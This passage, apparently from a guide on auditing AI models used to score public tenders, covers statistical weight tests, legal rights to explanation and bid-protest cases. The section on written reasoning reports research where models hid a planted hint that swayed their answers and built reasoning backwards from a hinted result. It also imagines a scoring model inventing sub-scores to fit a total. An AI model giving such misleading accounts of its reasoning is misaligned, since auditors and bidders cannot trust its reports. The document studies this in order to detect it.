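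Human accuracy is a low standard for an audit, though an agency could fairly argue that the model's description of its weights is about as accurate as a human evaluator's would be. The average error in the human studies was between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. If 1 stood for quality's weight of 50, even an error of 0.12 would be 6 points, which exceeds a tolerance of 5.

The errors at a correlation of 0.75 can be much larger. Weights drawn evenly between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 58. If the learned weights vary about as much, the typical error left after using the report to predict them is

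58 × √(1 − r²)

At r = 0.75 that is 38 points, and at r = 0.5 it is 50. So a report with a correlation of 0.75 removes only about a third of the uncertainty the auditor would have without a report.

The same problem is easy to see with three criteria. Suppose the model reports 50/30/20, and compare that report with two sets of weights it might really be using:

| | Quality | Price | Sustainability | Correlation with the report |
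|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 50 | 30 | 20 | |
| Price overweighted | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Weights too equal | 40 | 32 | 28 | 1.00 |

With weights of 45/45/10, price counts as much as quality, and sustainability counts half as much as the law requires. If two bids tie on sustainability, and the first scores 80 on quality and 60 on price while the second scores 65 and 80, the first should win by 1.5 points under the legal weights. Under 45/45/10, it loses by 2.25 points.

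As the last row shows, a model's reported weights can correlate perfectly with its real weights even when the weight reported for quality is 10 points too low, because correlation ignores the size of the differences between weights. An auditor comparing reported weights with recovered weights should subtract one from the other for each criterion.

None of these figures cover proxies. Plunkett and colleagues described each option with five numbers, and the models had to report on exactly those five. A bid also has prose, length and signs of incumbency, and a form for reporting the weights of quality, price and sustainability has no line for them.

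### Naming the most important attribute

An agency may settle for a simpler statement, such as "this bid won mainly on quality". Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested statements like this on four models, including GPT-5-mini, each with reasoning on and off. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. The model had to pick one option and name the attribute that mattered most.

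Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression for each model from 400 training problems per theme. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its coefficient times the difference between the options on that attribute. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. Suppose efficacy has a coefficient of 1.2 and safety 0.8, and drug A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety. The contributions are +1.2 and −1.6, so the regression predicts drug B, and safety is the driver.

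On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. This match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software with reasoning off to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning on.

The 61.0% agreement rate probably understates how accurately the model reports its driver. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. If it never does, agreement in the 80.4% of cases that the regression predicts correctly is 61.0 ÷ 80.4, or about 76%. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from cases where the top two attributes contributed about equally. Freedman and Toni also calculated the driver from the option the model actually chose, and reports then disagreed with it in 42.0% of these close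 cases, but in only 11.0% of cases where one attribute was clearly ahead.

In two control versions, Freedman and Toni replaced the drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. The models named these attributes in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

When the model's report and the regression disagree about which attribute drove a choice, either could be wrong. The researchers therefore ran an occlusion check on 314 such cases, hiding one attribute and repeating the choice. Hiding the attribute that the regression identified as the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute that the model named. Some of these changes must be random, since the models didn't always repeat a choice even when nothing had changed, but the gap still suggests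 that the regression was right more often than the models' own reports.

Asking the models in a separate call to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1, didn't help much. These answers were more consistent from one run to the next, but the top-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, practically the same rate as before. So a supplier can't show that its model's explanation is right just by showing that the model gives the same one every time.

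### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers usually test this reasoning by planting a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether, when the hint changes the answer, the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint about 25% and 39% of the time. The review also describes a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it.

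A scoring model could do the same with a tender. It might arrive at a total of 74 for a bid and then write sub-scores that add up to 74 when weighted 50/30/20. An auditor who recalculated the total would find no error in the arithmetic.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that a model's written reasoning tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to get the answer. However, models may also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Current models can probably add up three weighted marks without writing anything down, so their written reasoning about the weighted sum need not reflect how they computed it.

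The auditor can test directly whether the score depends on the written reasoning if the system allows edits to it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning and checks whether the rest of the answer follows them. In a tender, the auditor could change the written quality mark from 80 to 60 and let the model continue. With a quality weight of 50%, the total should fall by 10. If it stays at 74, the written sum did not influence the score.

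The problem also shows up without artificial hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for it in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The method varies one feature of the applications, tests whether the decisions shift significantly, and discards the feature if the model's reasoning mentions it. The hiring test found features that influenced decisions but that the model's reasoning never mentioned, as Karvonen and Marks had found with race.

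### The right to an explanation

European data protection law gives some applicants a right to more than the model's own account. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her a bad risk. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. The stated weighting did not match the actual result, which is the kind of discrepancy an auditor worries about.

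The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. So if the real profile differed from the one that equal weighting produced, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the real one. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual edit, which, unlike a statement of weights, someone with access to the model can check by running the model.

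An expert for the Vienna court had also wanted the formula, the value CK received on each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. That list would have let someone check the company's account against its results, much as a regression on past scores does. The Court of Justice didn't require the company to give CK all of this. If a company objects that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

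The judgment leaves a large gap for tenders, because the right belongs to natural persons and covers their personal data. A cleaning company that loses a contract can't use it. A researcher who applies for a fellowship or a school leaver who applies to a university might be able to. But the right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a funder whose panel makes the final choice will argue that it doesn't apply.

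### What a self-report may be used for

A self-report can help the auditor decide what to test. If the model's reasons for several bids include praise for their "professional presentation", the auditor should run the polish edit early. The comment doesn't prove that polish earned points, but it is easy to follow up, and a form with three criteria would have missed it.

Asking the model can also reveal a clerical error. If it answers 40/40/20, its instructions may contain an outdated version of the call, which the auditor can check by reading them.

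For anything more, the auditor should turn the explanation into a prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they help predict the effect of an edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Their automated investigations cost roughly $1 to $2 each and, in models that reason in writing, found causes that the reasoning didn't reveal.

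Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved, even on kinds of prompts not in the training data. But as they point out, anyone with access to the model can run the edit instead. If an agency says its model ignored incumbency, the auditor can write down the prediction that removing the buyer's in-house jargon will not change the score, then remove the jargon and check.

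## Decide whether the weights were honoured

Suppose the tests on the example tender recover a weight of 0.47 for quality, with a standard error of 0.03. The prescribed weight is 0.50, and the auditor wrote down a tolerance of 0.05 before starting. An ordinary test finds no significant difference between 0.47 and 0.50, but that result alone doesn't justify passing the model.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show compliance

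The ordinary test checks whether the data contradict a weight of exactly 0.50. They don't, because the estimate is one standard error below 0.50, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time if the weight were 0.50. But the data don't contradict a weight of 0.43 either, and 0.43 is outside the tolerance. A model with the wrong weight is also more likely to pass when the auditor checks fewer bids, because the larger standard error makes the difference harder to detect.

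An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the weight is wrong by at least the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. The auditor calculates a 90% interval,

recovered weight ± 1.645 × standard error,

and checks whether all of it lies within the tolerance. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.) Here the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.52, and the tolerance from 0.45 to 0.55. The lower end sticks out, so the auditor has not shown equivalence.

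The two tests can disagree in either direction:

| Recovered weight | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test against 0.50 | Verdict with a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.42 to 0.52 | No significant difference | Undecided |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.19 to 0.51 | No significant difference | Undecided |
| 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.454 to 0.486 | Significant difference | Complies |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.37 to 0.43 | Significant difference | Breaks the rule |

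The effect of an "undecided" result depends on who has the burden of proof. A buyer should have to show that a model complies before starting to use it, so an undecided result means the buyer needs more data. A losing bidder who wants to overturn an award can't use an undecided result as proof of a breach.

### Who should set the tolerance

In *TNS Dimarso*, the Court of Justice set no margin for its ban on altering the published weights. Taken literally, that means a tolerance of zero, which no finite amount of data can confirm, so somebody has to choose a tolerance above zero. The buyer is the natural one to do it, because it answers for the award, and bidders could object in time if it published the figure in the call. The supplier, who gains from a wide tolerance, shouldn't choose it, and neither should an auditor who has already seen the results.

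The best ground for choosing a figure is its effect on awards. If weight d moves from price to quality, the gap between two bids changes by

d × (difference in quality − difference in price).

Bid A leads Bid B by 20 points on quality and trails by 35 on price, so moving one percentage point of weight from price to quality changes the gap by 0.55 points. Bid B won by half a point, so a shift of less than one percentage point reverses the result. If the margin had been 6 points, reversing it would have taken a shift of about 11 percentage points. A buyer can do this calculation for its past tenders and choose a tolerance that would have changed, say, no more than one award in a hundred.

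Using the same tolerance in points for every criterion is probably a bad idea, because five points is a tenth of quality's weight but a quarter of sustainability's. A tolerance of a tenth of each weight would allow 45 to 55 for quality, 27 to 33 for price and 18 to 22 for sustainability. Features that should have no weight, such as polish, need their own tolerance around zero.

Where the law lets a buyer publish a range instead of a single weight, such as 45% to 55%, the buyer can probably choose any weight in the range but not apply 45% to one bid and 55% to another. The range would then not be a tolerance for weights that vary between bids.

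### How many pairs of bids it takes

For paired edits, the number of pairs needed to detect a weight error is

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ (δ × d))²

where σ is the random variation in a single score, δ is the weight error and d is the size of the edit in points. The 2.8 comes from testing at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the error (1.96 + 0.84). If σ is 4 points and independent from one run to the next, detecting an error of 0.05 takes about 1,000 pairs with 10-point edits. Doubling the size of the edits cuts this to about 250.

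Showing compliance takes more, and much more when the model is slightly off:

| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | 10-point edits | 20-point edits |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an error of 0.05 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Show compliance within 0.05 if the weight is exactly right | 1,100 | 270 |
| Show compliance within 0.05 if the weight is really 0.47 | 4,950 | 1,240 |
| Show compliance within 0.02 if the weight is exactly right | 6,850 | 1,710 |

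About 90 pairs of 20-point edits would give the standard error of 0.03 in the example. If the true weight is 0.47, the auditor needs roughly fourteen times as many pairs to have a good chance of passing the model, so the supplier might find it cheaper to fix the weight.

An auditor short of bids can run each version several times and average the scores, but this reduces only the random variation between runs. If that were the only variation, 63 pairs of 10-point edits with 16 runs of each version would be as precise as 1,000 pairs with one run. If the model's weight on quality also differs from bid to bid, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.022 with 63 pairs but barely changes with 1,000. Several edits of the same bid aren't fully independent, so the analysis has to group them by bid.

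### Several criteria at once

A model must pass the test on every criterion. The auditor can run each test at the usual 5% level, because a model that breaks the rule on even one criterion still has at most a 5% chance of passing overall. However, requiring a pass on every criterion makes lawful models more likely to fail. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a lawful model, the model passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about 380 pairs of 20-point edits per criterion.

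A conjoint design varies all three criteria together, so each run helps estimate all three weights. With a weaker and a stronger version of each criterion, there are eight combinations, and testing 95 base bids in all eight takes 760 runs. Separate tests would take 2,280 runs.

Each extra test raises the risk of wrongly accusing a model. An auditor who tests three criteria and ten placebo features for significant differences, each at the 5% level, has a 49% chance of finding at least one fault in a lawful model. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.4% for each. The auditor can also treat a surprising result as a lead and repeat that one test on new bids.

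### Count the awards that would change

Whether a model meets the tolerance does not show whether it changed any awards, so the auditor should also rescore past competitions with the prescribed weights and count how many winners change.

With separate scoring, this is a matter of redoing the sums. With holistic scoring, the auditor can correct each total:

corrected total = model's total + Σ (prescribed weight − recovered weight) × sub-score

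The earlier model applies weights of 60/20/20 instead of 50/30/20 and gives Bid A 74 and Bid B 69. Correcting the weights changes Bid A's total to 74 − 8 + 6 = 72 and Bid B's to 69 − 6 + 9.5 = 72.5, so Bid B wins instead of Bid A. As in the regression, the sub-scores used in this correction should come from a panel, not from the model.

Random variation in the scores also changes awards, and the auditor has to count those cases separately. When two bids are half a point apart and each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, a model with exactly the right weights picks the wrong bid 46% of the time. Averaging 16 runs of each bid only reduces that to 36%. In a tender that close, the award is largely down to chance, and correcting the weights won't help much.

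Even if none of 40 awards changes, the true share of awards that change could be as high as about 7%.

### The harm a protester has to show

For GAO to uphold a protest, an American bidder who proves an error must also show that it would have had "a substantial chance of receiving the award" without the error. The bidder doesn't have to prove that it would have won, and GAO doesn't set a numerical threshold for a substantial chance.

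GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) contains, in effect, an award-change analysis in words. Salient bid $550.2 million for a defence agency's cloud computing work and lost to a rival that bid $472.2 million. Salient had received the lowest possible rating on two of the three main technical factors. Without examining whether those ratings were right, GAO assumed the highest rating on both and observed that Salient would then have equalled the winner on quality but still cost about 15% more. The agency had already turned down another firm in that position, so Salient had no substantial chance of winning.

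The Court of Federal Claims, where bidders can also sue, applies a similar test. The law firm Pillsbury describes a 2025 case in which the court agreed that the Department of Energy had applied unstated criteria in awarding a $128 million contract, but let the award stand because the error hadn't affected the outcome.

After rescoring the bids, an auditor can tell a protester or the agency how likely each losing bid was to win under the prescribed weights, which is more useful than a yes or no. This probability should allow for uncertainty in the weights and the sub-scores. If the model departed from the prescribed weights, the auditor should report it even when no award changed, because the same model may later score a closer tender.

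### *Trax v. United States*

A pending lawsuit may show how an American court deals with an alleged AI error in scoring. The Army wanted a contractor to support weapons testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), Trax bid $420.0 million, and Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, bid $449.4 million. Mission capability was the most important factor, and the factors other than price together were significantly more important than price. Both firms were rated outstanding on mission capability, but the evaluators recorded more strengths for Southwest Range:

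| Subfactor | Trax | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing (more important) | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |

The official who made the award decided that this superiority was worth paying $29.4 million more. Trax's one weakness was that it supposedly planned to reassign the existing staff by "mirroring" the range's organisation. Trax replied that its proposal used the word once, in a different section and about something else. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness but called the error harmless. GAO agreed that it was harmless and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. The official's comparison of the two firms rested on their strengths and never discussed the weakness, which also fell under the less important subfactor.

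Trax sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* reports that the complaint calls the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked. Trax argues that removing the weakness might have changed the award, given the $29.4 million premium. The Army declined to comment on the case. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, the Army says the deciding official did not use AI. Trax says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board used it.

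No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026, and nobody outside the Army can yet say whether a model wrote the weakness. The mistake isn't enough to tell, because either a language model or a tired evaluator could have attached a word from one section to the wrong topic.

Trax's argument about the strengths seems more important than its argument about the weakness, because GAO has already found that the award didn't depend on the weakness. Trax also says that the official simply adopted the board's findings, and that the record doesn't show whether a board member or a tool identified Southwest Range's strengths. If a tool did, and it searched one proposal more thoroughly than the other, deleting the weakness wouldn't be enough, and somebody would have to evaluate both proposals again.

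### The records a later test needs

The agency answered Salient's allegation about AI by attesting that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient didn't respond to this in its next filing, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned. The agency's statement is consistent with people doing all the work or approving a model's draft, and Salient had no document that would show which had happened.

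Five kinds of record would let someone check:

| Record | What a later tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date of each run | Run the same model again, or establish that the supplier has withdrawn it |
| Full instructions, including the weights | Compare them with the call, and change the weights to see how the score responds |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Find missing annexes and cut-off files |
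| Raw outputs of every run, including discarded ones | Trace a finding to the model, and see whether anyone reran it until they liked the answer |
| Human changes, with names, times and reasons | Separate the model's weights from the reviewers' |

If the board did use a tool, a tester could use these to investigate the disputed weakness in *Trax* by running the tool on Trax's proposal 50 times with the original instructions. If the "mirroring" weakness turned up in 30 runs, a model would be a plausible source. If it never turned up, the tool produces it less than about 6% of the time, and human error becomes more likely.

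Without records, bidders have to guess from the written evaluation how their proposals were scored. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) lists repetitive phrasing, factual mistakes and findings unrelated to the criteria as signs to look for. Bidders can reasonably complain about these faults, but committees produced all of them long before language models existed. The article also predicts disputes over whether agencies preserved their prompts, AI summaries and exchanges with the tool.

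Some agencies will find they never had the records. The Special Operations Command tool that Burr & Forman describe doesn't save its reports, and Tillipman points out in *Abdicated Judgment* that commercial licences often restrict access to logs. A buyer therefore has to secure the logs in its contract with the tool's supplier before the first tender.

A court can also block an award because the agency kept poor records. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January ruling that blocked an Army order because the Army had explained its technical evaluation too thinly for the court to review. *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract* (Setty, 2026) reports that, apparently in the same case, the court found a "substantial chance" that the protester would have won under a proper evaluation.

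### What American and European rules require

The main US rules on government use of AI come from the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum to all agencies, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as access to government programmes. Human oversight doesn't take a use out of the category. The agency then has to:

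- test the system before using it, by querying it and observing the outputs if the supplier won't open up the model
- write an impact assessment and have someone outside the development team review it
- monitor the system in use and plan for reassessment after significant modifications
- train the operators, provide human oversight and offer a route to human review where appropriate.

Whether scoring bids counts as high-impact is disputed. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm (2026) sees "no doubt" that it does, since a tool that assigns strengths and weaknesses affects who gets the contract. But evaluating bids isn't among the fifteen kinds of use presumed to be high-impact under the memorandum. Timm found more than 50 procurement-related uses in the civilian agencies' public inventories, including a health department tool for co-drafting technical evaluations. Only one of these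 uses was labelled high-impact.

The memorandum exempts the Defense Department only from publishing an AI strategy and an inventory of AI uses, although Timm also describes the department as exempt. The memorandum separately excludes national security systems, and it excuses the intelligence agencies from the high-impact practices. The Army may therefore have to follow those practices for an ordinary evaluation tool if the tool counts as high-impact.

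Even full compliance with the memorandum wouldn't show that a tool gave the evaluation factors their stated importance, because the memorandum doesn't require agencies to check this. An agency could easily include the weight tests in the testing it must already do. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a losing bidder can't sue just because an agency skipped a step the memorandum requires.

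The EU's AI Act classifies systems that decide admission to education as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include the evaluation of tenders. A university that scores applicants with a model is therefore subject to stricter duties that generally don't apply to a town scoring bids from cleaning companies. These duties include technical documentation, human oversight and automatic logs, which the user must keep for at least six months. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the auditor has to check which date applies to the system.

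Six months is short for this purpose. Trax sued fourteen months after the Army issued its solicitation, and audits often start even later. A buyer should keep its logs at least as long as the rest of the tender file.

### Retest after every change

A pass applies only to the model version, instructions and settings that were tested. Vought requires reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning one that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. But a buyer can't know whether an update has done this without running some tests.

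After every update, the buyer can run a short screen by testing the model on a fixed set of edited pairs. About 63 pairs with 20-point edits give an 80% chance of detecting a weight error of 0.10. If the screen suggests a problem, the buyer can run a full test. The set must stay secret, because a supplier could otherwise tune the model to it.

The buyer should compare the new version with the prescribed weight, not with the old version. Both versions' scores vary at random, so detecting a difference of 0.05 between them takes about twice as many pairs as detecting the same difference from the prescribed weight. A series of small changes could also move the weight from 0.50 to 0.40 even if each version looks acceptable compared with the previous one.

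The same screen is needed when the instructions, scoring scale or reasoning setting changes, or when a new kind of applicant appears, such as the first foreign bidders. The buyer should fix the model version by contract during a live tender. If the supplier changes it anyway, the buyer has to rescore every bid with the same version.

### What human reviewers change

In most systems a person can overrule the model, and the weights that bidders face then depend on how often and how far the person does so. If reviewers move each score a fraction a of the way from the model's view to their own,

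final weight = (1 − a) × model's weight + a × reviewers' weight.

Suppose the model gives quality a weight of 0.35 and the reviewers, working without it, would give 0.50. If they move the weight a fifth of the way from the model's figure to their own, the final weight is 0.38. Even though careful people have reviewed every file, 12 points of the original 15-point gap remain.

Many reviewers probably move less than that. Tillipman warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in a purchasing workforce that is short of time and experience. US rules require the award to represent the deciding official's "independent judgment". Tillipman wants AI tools to give readable reasons that follow the published criteria and cite passages in the proposal, and wants evaluators to be able to reject those reasons, not just do "cosmetic editing". These conditions make good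 review possible, but meeting them isn't evidence that it happens.

A buyer can measure how far reviewers correct the model's marks in a trial run on old bids. The buyer raises the model's quality mark by 10 points on a random half of the files, then gives all the files to reviewers who know only that they are taking part in a test. If the reviewers' final marks are 8 points higher on that half, they have corrected only a fifth of the increase. The buyer can also plant false weaknesses and count how many the reviewers catch. In *Trax*, the evaluation board failed to remove the unsupported weakness, whether a person or software wrote it, and it stayed in the findings that the deciding official recounted.

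Reviewers can also distort the scores of a lawful model, for instance by regularly adding points for the incumbent. The auditor should therefore estimate the weights twice, once from the model's raw scores and once from the final scores.

### From symptom to cause

Most odd results have at least two possible explanations, and one of them is often innocent:

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
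|---|---|---|
| The interval extends past the tolerance | Too few pairs, or a weight near the limit | Add pairs and see whether the interval shrinks to one side |
| Regression gives quality too little weight | Noise in the panel's marks, or a real shortfall | Paired edits with blind expert marks |
| Regression passes but better prose raises the score | Polish acts as a proxy, or the edit improved the plan | Blind marks on both versions, then the excess over the lawful change |
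| Sub-scores rise and fall together | Halo effect, or bids that really are good or bad all round | Bids that are strong on one criterion and weak on another |
| New weights in the instructions barely move the score | The model ignores them, or the bid has similar sub-scores throughout | Repeat with bids whose sub-scores differ widely |
| Weights look right but the wrong bid wins | A cap or threshold near the top, or random variation | Slopes around winners and runners-up, with repeated runs |
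| Incumbents score higher | Better plans, or incumbency as a proxy | Remove the signs of incumbency in stages and have experts mark each version |
| Scores shift partway through a tender | A new model version, or a different mix of bids | Rescore a fixed set of earlier bids |
| The model passes but the final scores don't fit the weights | Reviewers' changes, or an error in the last calculation | Recalculate the totals, then compare raw outputs with the log of changes |
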